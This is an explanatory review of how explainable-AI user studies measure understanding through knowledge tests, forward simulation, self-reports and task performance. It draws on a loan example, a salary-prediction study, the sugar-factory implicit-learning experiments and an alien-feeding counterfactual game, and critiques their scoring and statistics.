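# Measuring what users learn from an explanation: knowledge tests and task performance in explainable-AI studies

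## What it means to learn from an explanation, and four ways to measure it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations, such as a sentence, a chart or a highlighted region, that accompany a system's output and give some account of where it came from. To find out whether people learn from these explanations, researchers typically have participants work with an AI system, some with explanations and some without, and then test them or ask how well they understand it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and found that explanations tend to increase people's sense that they understand, but have mixed effects on the understanding they can demonstrate.

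### One refused loan

Suppose Mara applies to a bank for a loan of $11,000. She enters her monthly income ($2,500), existing debt ($6,000), the amount requested, her age, and her years at her current address. The bank's model follows a rule that Mara cannot see. It approves a loan when existing debt plus the requested amount is at most six times monthly income, and it ignores age and years at the current address. Mara's total is $17,000, which exceeds her limit of $15,000, so the model rejects her application.

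The bank might give Mara a counterfactual explanation, which states how the output would have differed if certain inputs had been different: "Had you asked for $9,000, the model would have approved the loan." *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) treats a refused loan as the prototypical case for this kind of explanation. The explanation is appealing because it is short and gives her something to do, but it leaves a lot out. The model would also have approved her original application if her debt had been $4,000, and she has no way of knowing that.

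The bank might instead give Mara a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used algorithms that compute such scores. Her attribution could be a chart with long bars beside income, debt and requested amount, and no bars beside age and address. She would learn from it which entries counted, but not how much less to ask for.

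Suppose Mara gets the counterfactual explanation, applies again for $9,000 and receives the loan. This result measures her task performance, which is how well a person does the task that the explanation should help with. A researcher then shows her a neighbor's application, with an income of $5,000, no debt and a request for $20,000, and asks her what the model will decide. This is forward simulation, which means predicting the AI's output for a new case without seeing that output. Mara has concluded that the bank does not lend much above $9,000, so she predicts a refusal. The model approves the application because the neighbor's limit is $30,000.

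The next measure is a knowledge test, a set of questions about the system that the researcher scores against known correct answers. It measures explicit knowledge, which is what a person can state about how a system works. When Mara is asked which of the five entries affect the decision, she ticks only the requested amount. The last measure is self-reported understanding. Mara rates her agreement with "I understand how the model decides" as 6 out of 7, because the advice worked. A researcher would call the explanation a success based on the second application alone, but a failure based on the neighbor's form alone.

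### The model, the subject matter and the chart

Mara might have learned something about the bank's model, or she might instead have learned something about lending, such as that existing debt makes people worse risks. Or she might only have learned how to read the bank's charts. Researchers call all of these "understanding".

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, put part of this in symbols. The function *f* gives the true answer for each case (would this person repay?), *g* gives the model's prediction, and the model's error *z* is 1 where the two disagree and 0 elsewhere. A person has a rough version of all three. Forward simulation and questions about influential inputs test the person's version of *g*. The accuracy of decisions made with the AI's help tests their version of *f*, and their skill in following good advice and rejecting bad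 advice tests their version of *z*. When there are only two possible answers and the person can see the prediction, knowing *z* is equivalent to knowing *f*, because anyone who knows whether the prediction is wrong also knows the right answer. A loan officer needs to know *f*, while an applicant who plans to appeal cares more about *g* and *z*.

Rong and colleagues list learning to read the explanation as its own category and regard it as a sanity check. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan study in which participants separately rated how well they understood the loan attributes, the information from the AI, and the explanations. Those who received counterfactuals rated their understanding of the explanations lower than those who received feature-based ones. A single question about "understanding the system" would have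 combined all three kinds of understanding in one rating.

Any one score can come from any of these sources. Suppose a forward simulation test uses a loan model that is right about repayment 80 percent of the time. A credit expert who ignored the explanation and correctly predicted who would repay in every case would match the model 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin. She would appear to have learned a good deal about the model despite having learned nothing. A participant who studied the chart but read the bars the wrong way round would score badly for a reason that has little to do with lending or the model.

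Designers mostly compute explanations from *g*. Chen and colleagues also derive from their framework that such explanations can improve a person's understanding of the model, but not of the true answer or the model's errors unless the person brings some intuition about the task. A chart that puts most of the weight on age helps Mara catch a mistake only if she already has a view on whether age should matter.

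### Separate abilities or a single chain

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe understanding by what a person can do, and they sort the relevant abilities into six clusters:

- recognizing what an output denotes
- assessing whether it is adequate
- predicting what the system will output for a given input
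- intervening, which means acting on the input or the system to reach a goal
- explaining the causes of an output or the workings of the system
- designing such a system from its components

They arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but say that someone may have a higher ability without the ones below it.

Predicting means working out the decision from the form. A person can learn to do this by watching enough cases, without any idea of the mechanism. Acting means starting from the decision she wants and working out what change would produce it. Explaining requires her to put her knowledge into words, which acting does not. On this account, Mara has one of these abilities and lacks the other two, and there is no further fact about whether she "really" understands.

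Some evidence suggests that people can gain one of these abilities without gaining another. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that counterfactual explanations helped people see how to change an outcome, but could leave them worse at predicting the system than people who had received no explanation. The paper interprets this as a sign that counterfactuals draw attention to the few inputs a person can change and away from the general pattern. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the related point that a person who can simulate a process step by step may still not understand the underlying phenomenon, much as knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is so.

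One objection is that a person might parrot an explanation, or guess correctly between two possible predictions, and so appear to have an ability she lacks. Speith and colleagues respond with stricter tests, in which participants rephrase the explanation or make predictions across a range of altered cases. They would exclude self-reports, which cannot separate a sense of understanding from the ability itself. Another objection is that a person might understand well but be unable to say so. They largely concede this, and say that they are offering a workable concept for research, not a theory of what understanding ultimately is.

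Researchers have not settled how much a single ability proves. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, take the cautious view that predicting successfully is evidence of understanding but does not capture all of it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts the account more loosely and counts a person as understanding something if and only if she has "one or several" of the abilities. By that standard Mara understands the model, which seems too generous because she would give her neighbor bad advice.

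A simpler picture is common in the field. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe a chain in which a good explanation gives the user a good mental model (an internal picture of how the system works), which then produces appropriate trust and good performance. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, draw much the same chain as a causal diagram for an online game about feeding aliens. If the chain holds, researchers can infer good understanding from good performance without measuring understanding separately.

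Hoffman and colleagues warned that this is "not to be taken for granted." They cite earlier work in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better, and they recommend using more than one method to find out what users think. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the XAI program of the US defense research agency DARPA, also favors prediction tasks followed by interviews. But Hoffman and colleagues also suggest examining the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and, if these correlate with performance, using performance as a proxy for mental models in later studies. So few participants provide a weak basis for this, because a correlation among twelve people must reach nearly 0.6 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

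Someone who believes in the chain would find Mara's results puzzling and naturally suspect that one of the tests was bad, while someone who thinks in terms of separate abilities would find them unremarkable. But the second view is compatible with any pattern of scores, so it doesn't help a researcher decide whether a person really has one ability without the other or a poor test only makes it look that way.

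### What a knowledge test contains

Scoring requires a ground truth, the rule that the system follows. The rule at Mara's bank is one line long, but the rule followed by a model trained on real data may be hard to state, so some researchers build artificial systems. Baer and colleagues simulated both their data and their classifier so that they would know exactly which part of each input decided the output.

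In the most common knowledge question, people mark the relevant inputs. It is quick to score, but the score can overstate what they learned. If the researcher gives Mara a point for each entry she classifies correctly, she earns three out of five, one for marking the requested amount and two for leaving age and address blank. The chance level, the expected score from random answers, is two and a half.

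"What would happen if" questions go further, because they test whether people know what an input does as well as whether it matters. For example, Mara could be asked whether the model would have approved $11,000 if her debt had been $2,000 lower. The correct answer is yes. Some researchers have participants change the inputs themselves until the output flips. Researchers need to choose the changes they ask about carefully, since Mara has already read that $9,000 would succeed and could answer a question about that figure from memory.

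In free description, participants write down the rule instead of choosing from options. This prevents them from scoring by random guessing, but someone has to grade what they write. As one way to do this, Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's three-sentence account of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The grader can then count how many of these appear in the participant's description. However, a participant who knows the rule but writes badly will lose points.

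*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) combined several kinds of question in a single test. With a model's advice, 112 online participants judged whether people in census records earned more than $100,000 a year. This is a proxy task, meaning a simplified stand-in for a real decision. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence, and a third saw both of these and how often the model was right for each of the two answers. The fourth group saw all of this plus two feature attributions, one for the person being judged and one averaged over everybody. Its members first had to correctly answer at least two of three questions about reading the charts. After 16 trials, everyone took a nine-question test. The last column shows how many more questions, on average, the group with attributions answered correctly than the group with predictions alone.

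| Kind of question | Questions | Options each | Advantage with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least influential input overall | 2 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Most influential input for one person | 1 | 8 | 0.64 |
| Which change would flip the prediction | 2 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Forward simulation | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Is this prediction correct? | 2 | 2 | −0.04 |

Someone answering at random would get just under three of the nine questions right, two of them from the four questions with two options. Papantonis and Belle sensibly analyzed each kind of question separately. When asked which input was most influential for one person, 64.3 percent of the group with attributions answered correctly, but nobody in the other three groups did. Random guessing among the roughly 84 people in those three groups should have produced about ten correct answers, so they were evidently not guessing. Presumably they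 shared a belief about what determines salaries and assumed the model followed it, so their knowledge of the subject pushed their score on the model below chance.

Their self-ratings barely reflected this. Participants who had seen bare predictions rated their understanding of the model about as highly as those who had seen attributions, and the difference of 5.6 percent was not statistically significant. The rating may be a good measure of how people feel, but it lacks validity as a measure of what they know. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what researchers take it to measure, while reliability is the degree to which it gives the same person the same score when nothing relevant has changed. A test can be reliable without being valid, because people may report the same misplaced confidence every time.

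The attributions did not help with the salary judgments either. With the model's help, the group that had them was right 78.3 percent of the time, against 77.9 percent for the group with predictions alone and 79.9 percent for the group that had everything except the attributions. This is a dissociation, a result in which one measure of learning rises while another does not. Chen and colleagues' argument suggests one possible explanation, that the attributions taught people about *g* while the salary task depended on *f*. Spotting wrong predictions also depends on *f*, so the flat result there fits this explanation. Papantonis and Belle put that flat result down to practice, because every group had spent the whole session judging the model's predictions.

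These results could have more mundane causes. Participants with attributions were already right 76.7 percent of the time before they saw the model's advice on each case, compared with 70.5 percent in the group with predictions alone, so they had less to gain from the advice. The score for spotting errors is based on two questions with two options each, so someone guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −0.5 to 0.42 of a question, which does not rule out a benefit almost as large as the one for forward simulation.

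## The sugar factory: people who control a system but cannot answer questions about it

Papantonis and Belle's dissociation resembles a well-known earlier result in psychology. In 1984, two researchers in Oxford reported that people who ran a simulated sugar factory got better at running it but not at answering questions about it. Some psychologists concluded that people have two separate ways of learning, one of which leaves them with skills they cannot put into words. Others thought the questions did not test what the players had learned. The factory follows one short rule, so anyone can work out what a player could have learned from a given series of moves.

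### The factory and its rule

The game comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. On each turn the player chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200 in steps of 100, and the computer then shows how much sugar the factory has produced, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. The goal is to reach 9,000 tons and stay there. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds, *P* the output in thousands of tons and *t* the number of the turn, the factory follows this rule:

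P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1)

Any result below 1 becomes 1, and any result above 12 becomes 12. A player who employs 800 workers after an output of 5,000 tons gets 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. After an output of 9,000 tons, the same 800 workers produce 7,000 tons.

Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, and a player thinks that 9,000 tons must take 900 workers. Entering 9 gives 18 − 6 = 12. Entering it again gives 18 − 12 = 6, and the output swings between these two values as long as she keeps entering 9. But if the output is already 9, entering 9 gives 18 − 9 = 9, and she stays on target. In the real game, a random component disturbs both patterns. On about two-thirds of turns, it moves the output one step above or below what the rule gives. Outputs of 8,000 and 10,000 tons also count as on target.

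Berry and Broadbent gave the same rule a second cover story, in which the player chats with a "computer person" and tries to keep it very friendly. After playing, people answered written questions. A typical question gave a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and people had to predict the factory's output if the next workforce was 900 (the answer is 12,000 tons). This is a knowledge test, but it closely resembles forward simulation. To run the factory, the player must reason in the opposite direction, from the output she wants to the workforce that will produce it.

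### What practice and instruction changed

In the first experiment, players hit the target on significantly more turns in their second block of 30 than in their first, but they scored no higher on the questions after the second block than after the first. Their answers to open questions showed even less knowledge. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reports that many players protested that they were "unable to put it into words", and others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the amount of sugar.

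Another experiment produced the opposite result. Between the two blocks, one group received a detailed explanation, essentially the rule in words, of how the input and the previous output determined the next output. These players then answered more questions correctly than players who had not received the explanation, but hit the target no more often. Thinking aloud while playing changed neither score by itself, but combining it with the explanation improved control.

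Instruction alone therefore resembles Papantonis and Belle's feature attributions, which improved people's answers about the model but not their salary judgments. The verbal rule is also awkward to use, because to choose a workforce the player has to rearrange it, adding the last output to the target and halving the result. Thinking aloud may have prompted instructed players to do that arithmetic, though the experiment does not establish this.

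Berry and Broadbent also compared individual players, and found that those who controlled the system better tended to give worse answers. Nine of the ten correlations between control and question scores were negative. But the ten ranged from −0.80 to 0.21, with an average of −0.31, and only one was significantly below zero by itself. This is weaker evidence for a trade-off than its later fame suggests.

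### The case for two ways of learning

Implicit learning, as Dienes and Berry use the term, means learning the structure of a fairly complex situation, often without intending to, in a way that makes the knowledge hard to express. For example, most people speak their native language grammatically but could not state its rules.

Broadbent and his colleagues proposed that people have two modes of learning. In the selective mode, they choose a few variables, test ideas about them with effort, and can report the result. In the passive mode, they accumulate information about which events occur together. On this view, practice at the factory mostly engages the passive mode and improves control, while verbal instruction engages the selective mode and improves answers to questions. If the two modes also interfere with each other, the best players should be among the worst at answering questions.

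Supporters also had evidence beyond the original experiments. Dienes and Berry describe a later study of two simplified computer persons. One responded to the player's current message and the other to the message before it, which made the pattern much harder to notice. Advising players to work out the pattern helped them with the first person but hurt them with the second. Skill at handling a person of the harder kind carried over to another person but not to a transport system with the same equation. Patients with amnesia controlled the sugar factory as well as other people in their first session and fell behind only in a second session. If controlling the factory depended on facts that players could consciously recall, the patients should have struggled from the start.

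The most direct test came from Hayes and Broadbent in 1988. They let people learn one of the two simplified persons, then changed the equation so that the person became friendlier than the player's message instead of less friendly. Without distraction, the change hurt players with the harder person more. When players had to produce random letters or digits at the same time, it hurt those with the easier person more. This reversal is difficult to explain by a difference in difficulty between the tasks, but it is what one would expect if distraction disabled only the selective mode. Green and Shanks found no sign of the reversal when they repeated the experiment in 1993. They suspected that Hayes and Broadbent had included people who had barely learned anything before the equation changed.

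### Why good players see less of the factory

The negative correlations may have a simpler explanation. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) starts by listing everything the factory can do. Twelve possible previous outputs and twelve possible workforces make 144 combinations. If we ignore the random component, each combination leads to a definite next output, a step the paper calls a transition. Berry and Broadbent's questions are, in effect, a sample of these 144 transitions.

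If a player reaches 9,000 tons and keeps entering 900 workers, then without the random component she stays on target and sees the same one of the 144 transitions every turn. A player who keeps missing sees many more of them, so she has more relevant experience to draw on when both take the test. Good control therefore leads to fewer correct answers because the player sees less of how the factory behaves, and this explanation does not require a second way of learning.

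Buchner and colleagues expected the trade-off only among people who had learned something but had not discovered the rule. Someone who learns nothing will do badly at both tasks, and someone who works out the rule will do well at both. A player might also miss the target by swinging between the same two outputs, and so learn little from her misses.

They tested this with 38 students in Bonn, who played two blocks of 30 turns and then answered twelve questions. An answer counted as correct if it was within one step of the true output, so random guessing would earn at most three points on average. The students averaged five points. Their control improved only from 7.6 to 9.1 turns on target. This gain was not statistically significant, so the original effect of practice did not clearly reappear.

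In the second block, students who saw more distinct transitions were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Both results fit the sampling argument. But the correlation between control and correct answers, which the argument was meant to explain, was only −0.10, and its true value could easily be zero. In the first block, the correlation was 0.01.

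Students correctly answered 56 percent of the questions about transitions they had seen and 39 percent of the others. The average student had seen only about two of the twelve transitions on the test, so this 17-point advantage added about a third of a correct answer to the average score. Remembering exact transitions therefore cannot account for much of that score. Buchner and colleagues suggest that people also answered by analogy with similar transitions, which is plausible and would explain why they did better than guessing on the rest. The students who saw more transitions also took longer over each turn. They may have been exploring on purpose and thinking harder about what they saw, in which case the variety of their experience was not the only reason they answered well.

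Buchner and colleagues then looked for the intermediate learners, using a statistical method that assigns people to subgroups according to their control and question scores. One group contained ten students, who were mostly good at both or bad at both. Among the other 28, the correlation between control and question scores was −0.73. This result is largely circular, because removing people whose two scores are both high or both low leaves a group in which one score falls as the other rises, whatever the cause.

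Their defense is that the method did not use the number of transitions each student had seen. Among the 28, that number correlated at −0.67 with control and 0.64 with answers; among the other ten, both correlations were close to zero. This is better evidence, though the sorting would also produce some of the increase. When people who score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other, anything related to the gap between the scores will correlate more strongly with both.

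### More experience, fewer correct answers

The second experiment tried to change how much of the factory people saw. Of 81 students, 41 had the same target in all three blocks of 20 turns, and 40 had a new target in each block. Buchner and colleagues left out two students in the first group who did not finish the questions. The group with changing targets was expected to explore more of the factory and then score higher on the 24 questions. The table shows the results. Its correlations use control in the last block and the transitions seen over the whole game.

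| | Same target | New target each block |
|---|---|---|
| Different transitions seen | 31.1 | 39.5 |
| Correct answers, out of 24 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Turns on target in the last block, out of 20 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Correlation of transitions with control | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| Correlation of transitions with answers | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Correlation of control with answers | −0.21 | 0.00 |

The students with changing targets saw more transitions but answered fewer questions correctly, which Buchner and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that people need to see a transition several times before they can recall it, so students who spread 60 turns over too many transitions remember few of them. These students did know that the largest workforce always produces the largest output and the smallest workforce the smallest. They used this rule to answer correctly about transitions they had never seen.

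This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. This was the only one of the two experiments in which the researchers varied how much people saw, and its result contradicted the simple prediction that seeing more leads to knowing more. Among students with a constant target, the correlations resembled those in the first experiment, and the one between control and answers was again not significant. The method that had found two subgroups among the 38 students found none in either group here. This leaves a narrower claim, that differences in experience *can* produce a negative correlation without a second way of learning. Buchner and colleagues say that their results bear only on the negative correlations and not on other evidence for two modes.

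Buchner and colleagues also raise a problem with the control score. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment wrote that it was important to keep about 900 workers to get 9,000 tons. This misdescribes the factory but works fairly well in the game. The researchers simulated 5,000 players who entered 900 on all 30 turns. These players were on target 10.3 times on average, more often than the real students in either block. The comparison is rough, because each simulated player met a different series of random shifts while all the students met the same one. But a player can score respectably without learning anything from the factory's behavior, and questions about transitions will not reveal the rule of thumb she used.

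### Two demands on a test of awareness

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, generalize this problem into two requirements for any claim that people have learned something without being aware of it. The information criterion requires the test of awareness to cover the information that actually drives performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

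One of their examples shows how easily a researcher can ask for the wrong information. In the 1950s, experimenters had people say whatever words came to mind and murmured approval after every plural noun. People began producing more plural nouns but could not say what earned the approval. In 1961 Dulany showed that they mistakenly believed they should stay within one category, and that this happened to work. Someone who had just said "emeralds" and stayed with gems would probably say "rubies", which is another plural. These people knew what they were doing, but their answer didn't match the one the experimenters had in mind.

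A test's sensitivity depends on how much it helps people retrieve what they know. People recognize many things that they can't recall unaided, and nobody concludes that they learned those things unconsciously. An open question after the game removes most of the cues that were on the screen while people played. It is nearly impossible to prove that a test detects everything a person knows, so Shanks and St. John instead recommend making the tests of awareness and performance as similar as possible, apart from the instructions.

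Berry and Broadbent's questions may meet neither demand. A player might learn a list of moves such as "after 6,000 tons, employ 800 workers", which gives 16 − 6 = 10 and counts as on target. She could run the factory from this list without knowing what 900 workers would have produced. The same mismatch would explain the effect of instruction, since a player can know the rule in words without knowing the list. Shanks and St. John accept that people may well have two systems that store different kinds of knowledge. They deny only that anyone has shown one of them to be unconscious.

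Later studies asked questions that more closely resembled the game. Dienes and Berry describe a 1989 study in which Marescaux, Luc and Karnas gave players the last workforce and output and asked which workforce would bring the factory to its target. Players did better when the target was the one they had practiced and the situation came from their own session. In situations they had previously handled correctly, they gave the same response 57 percent of the time. Dienes and Fahey found in 1995 that players performed at chance on situations they had not met before. This would explain why players failed questions of the same form in earlier studies, where the researchers had made up the situations instead of taking them from the players' own games.

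These findings fit the idea of a list of memorized moves, which Dienes and Berry call a look-up table, but not every later result does. Prattini (2006), in *Knowledge representation acquired in a dynamic process control task*, tested people with a new target and a different scale, and found that what they had learned by practice transferred better than explicit knowledge did. A look-up table should be of little use for a new target, and Prattini concluded that the results did not support it. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence that the 1984 questions tested the wrong knowledge, but they are less sure which knowledge the questions should have tested.

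Shanks and St. John also suggest having each player instruct a partner, who then plays using only those instructions. Stanley and colleagues had already done much the same in 1989, asking players for complete instructions after every ten turns and giving the partners a transcript. According to Dienes and Berry, the instructions helped the partners only when given about four blocks after the players' own control had improved. This delay is among the better evidence that people can control a system before they can tell someone else how to do it. It doesn't show that the early knowledge was unconscious, because players may have had scattered hunches that they did not yet trust enough to pass on.

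People can also learn without their question scores improving. In *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, Sanderson (1989) ran four experiments on when skill at controlling a system is associated with verbal knowledge of it. Shanks and St. John conclude from this work that people start with beliefs about factories or transport systems and can revise them considerably without answering more accurately. Someone who replaces one wrong theory with another gets the same score. Answers begin to improve noticeably only after long practice.

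### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Dienes and Berry concede that players do well on direct questions about the knowledge they actually use, so the knowledge is not inaccessible in that sense. But they reply that Shanks and St. John use the wrong criterion. Borrowing a distinction from research on subliminal perception, they say that knowledge is below the objective threshold if people score at chance when asked for it directly, and below the subjective threshold if people can give the right answer but do not know that they know it.

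One way to check whether people are aware of their own knowledge is to test whether the answers they call pure guesses beat chance. The other is to test whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If they are not, they are unaware of their knowledge even though their answers are good. Dienes and Berry think this lack of awareness is closer to what most people mean by "unconscious". They found good support for it in experiments on artificial grammars, in which people judge whether strings of letters follow a hidden rule. For the sugar factory and similar games, they had only suggestive evidence, mainly that many players said they were guessing or relying on intuition.

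A more recent study, *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction*, collected such reports systematically, using a virtual avatar in place of a factory. In one task, people had to respond according to the pattern they had learned, and in another they had to avoid it. They managed both, but on about half of the trials they attributed their decision to something other than awareness of the pattern. Their self-reported understanding fell short of what they could do. Explanations of AI systems, by contrast, often leave people more confident of their understanding than their answers justify.

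The skeptics doubted that this rescues the original claim. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, re-examined the sugar factory task and found little evidence for a strong dissociation between control and awareness, as long as awareness means passing an objective test or giving a verbal report. Newell and Shanks extended the criticism to decisions in general in their review, *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). In reply, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that nobody had established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warned against concluding that unconscious influences do not exist. The two sides are closer than they were in 1984, and part of their remaining disagreement is about which meaning of "aware" matters.

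The other part is statistical, and it applies to any study that compares a performance score with a knowledge score. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* illustrates it with simulated people, who each have a single amount of knowledge, *S*. Performance is *a* × *S* plus random error, and awareness is *b* × *S* plus a separate random error. The simulated scores look much like real data that researchers have taken as evidence for two kinds of knowledge, even though the simulation has only one. A single quantity can produce most dissociations if the two scores respond to it at different rates.

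Even Berry and Broadbent's two opposite results do not rule this out. Suppose a little knowledge improves control, but improving the answers takes more. Practice would then improve control alone. The instructed players had also practiced, so instruction could have added enough knowledge to improve their answers but not their control. Instruction with thinking aloud could have added enough to improve control again. It seems a little contrived that control would improve, level off and then improve again, but the results do not exclude it.

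The simulations also show why researchers cannot pick out the players who scored at chance on the questions, find that they still ran the factory well, and conclude that they did so without knowledge. Some people score at chance because they were unlucky on the day. The group's average would rise on a second test, which is regression to the mean, so as a group they know more than their first scores indicate. The shorter and less reliable the knowledge test, the more such people end up in the "unaware" group. The same caution applies to the online game about feeding aliens, which has a similar structure, and to any explainable-AI study that singles out participants who failed the knowledge test but did well at the task.

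## The alien-feeding game: better play without better answers

In the alien-feeding game, as in the sugar factory, people learn a hidden rule by acting on a system and then answer questions about it. Kuhl and colleagues built the game to test whether counterfactual explanations help complete novices, and chose aliens because nobody has firm beliefs about what aliens eat. This avoids the problem in Papantonis and Belle's study, where many participants seem to have answered from their own ideas about salaries. In one version of the game, players who saw counterfactuals fed the aliens far better than those who didn't, but scored about the same on the questions.

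### Twelve meals and a hidden rule

The player starts with a pack of 20 aliens, called shubs, and feeds them 12 times. Each meal can contain zero to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree, a model that applies a series of if-then splits, uses the five leaf counts to predict how well the pack will do. Depending on the prediction, the pack gains or loses up to ten aliens, but it never falls below two.

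After every second meal, the player sees an overview of her last two meals and their effect on the pack. The control group sees nothing else. The counterfactual group also sees, for each meal, a combination of plants that would have given a better result. If a meal was already close to optimal, the player learns this instead of getting a counterfactual. The player then goes back to feeding, with all the plant counters reset to zero.

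In the first experiment, the rule involves plants 2, 4 and 5, while plants 1 and 3 have no effect. The pack does better as the number of leaves of plant 2 rises from one to five, but only if the meal also contains one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. This pattern does not continue to a sixth leaf of plant 2, so players can't win by always choosing the maximum. Suppose a player serves four leaves of plant 2, three of plant 4 and five of plant 5. Her pack shrinks because the meal has too much of plant 4, and the counterfactual might show the same meal with two leaves of plant 4. The second experiment drops the condition on plant 5, so only plants 2 and 4 matter.

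The three-plant rule is hard to discover by trial and error. Only 6 in 49 possible meals meet the conditions on plants 4 and 5, so someone choosing at random would meet them once or twice in a 12-meal game. With the two-plant rule, two in seven meals meet the condition, or three to four per game.

After the last meal, players answer one question about which plants were relevant to increasing the number of shubs and another about which were not. According to the supplement by Kuhl and colleagues, each question has five checkboxes with pictures of the plants, an instruction to select all that apply, and an "I do not know" option. The researchers call the answers self-reports but score them against the true rule, so the questions are a knowledge test.

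### Two rules, two patterns of results

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for each experiment in March 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed those who failed the attention checks or whose choices and answers suggested low effort, which left 39 people in the three-plant experiment and 43 in the two-plant one. On each question, a player earns one point, or "match", for each plant she correctly classifies as relevant or irrelevant, up to five. The table gives the average scores.

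| | Three plants, control | Three plants, counterfactuals | Two plants, control | Two plants, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players analyzed | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Matches on relevant plants | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| Matches on irrelevant plants | 2.42 | 3.21 | 2.86 | 2.82 |

With the three-plant rule, counterfactuals improved both play and answers. The counterfactual group's packs grew, while every player in the control group still had the minimum of two aliens at the end. The groups differed significantly from the ninth meal onward. On the questions, the effect sizes were 0.52 for relevant plants and 0.42 for irrelevant ones. By convention, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 is a large one.

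With the two-plant rule, some control players did increase their packs, but the counterfactual group had significantly larger packs from the fifth meal. Partial eta squared, which here measures how strongly pack growth depended on the group, was 0.44, compared with 0.15 for the three-plant rule. The groups' answers hardly differed, with an effect size of 0.09 for relevant plants. For irrelevant plants the paper reports 0.221, but its p-value of 0.86 implies about 0.03.

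The advantage in play may also be smaller than the published figures suggest. At the first meal where the groups separate, the paper reports a difference of 1.7 standard deviations for the three-plant rule and 1.5 for the two-plant rule, but the test statistics imply only about 0.8 and 0.7 in the usual units. The larger figures probably leave out the variation between players, which makes any gap between groups look bigger. The advantage grew over the following meals, so the basic result is not in doubt.

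The answers also don't show that the two groups knew the same amount. For relevant plants in the two-plant experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about −0.5 to 0.85 matches. This rules out a gain as large as the 1.1 matches in the three-plant experiment, but not a moderate one.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule let control players work out more on their own. They also warn that the match score may be too insensitive, since every player given counterfactuals identified plant 2 as relevant, but only 57 percent of the control group did. The way the score treats an unticked box makes this worry more serious.

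### What a player earns by ticking nothing

A player who flips a coin for each of the five checkboxes can expect 2.5 matches. But players can tick any number of boxes, and a cautious one might tick none. When two plants are relevant, that player scores 3 for correctly leaving the three irrelevant plants blank. Both groups in the two-plant experiment averaged about 3.

More generally, suppose *k* of the five plants are relevant and a player who knows nothing ticks each box with probability *p*. Her expected score on the question about relevant plants is

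*kp* + (5 − *k*)(1 − *p*)

This is 3 − *p* when two plants are relevant and 2 + *p* when three are. At *p* = ½ both give 2.5. But someone who ticks few boxes will score above 2.5 with the two-plant rule and below it with the three-plant rule, despite knowing equally little about both.

The control group in the three-plant experiment seems to have done this. Its 19 members averaged 1.895 matches on relevant plants, with a standard error of 0.072. Whole-number scores produce both figures only if 17 players scored 2 and two scored 1. Someone flipping coins would have less than a one-in-three chance of scoring exactly 2, so these players were not guessing in that way. A player could score 2 by ticking nothing or by ticking one right plant and one wrong one, but it is hard to see why nearly everyone would do the second. Most of them probably chose "I do not know" or left the boxes empty, which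 was reasonable given that nothing they fed the aliens had worked.

If so, the clear difference in answers with the three-plant rule is largely between players who answered and players who declined to. It still reflects knowledge, because the control players had little to report, but the scoring exaggerates it. A control player who guessed would have scored half a match more than one who said she didn't know.

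The average of 1.895 also implies that Kuhl and colleagues scored all 19 players, including any who chose "I do not know". *For Better or Worse* (2023), a later study that used the two-plant model, removed such answers before scoring. It again found that players did better in the game when counterfactuals showed them a better result.

The control group's average on relevant plants rose from 1.90 to 3.00 between the two experiments. A player who ticks nothing gets one more match under the two-plant rule, so almost all of the increase could have occurred without any learning. The control players in the two-plant experiment had learned something, since 12 of the 21 ticked plant 2, but an average of 3 means that they ticked as many wrong plants as right ones in total.

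The counterfactual group's score also hides many wrong answers. All 22 members ticked plant 2, which alone would put the group 22 matches above the score for blank answers. It finished only four above, so its members must have ticked irrelevant plants at least 18 times between them, and more if any of them also ticked plant 4.

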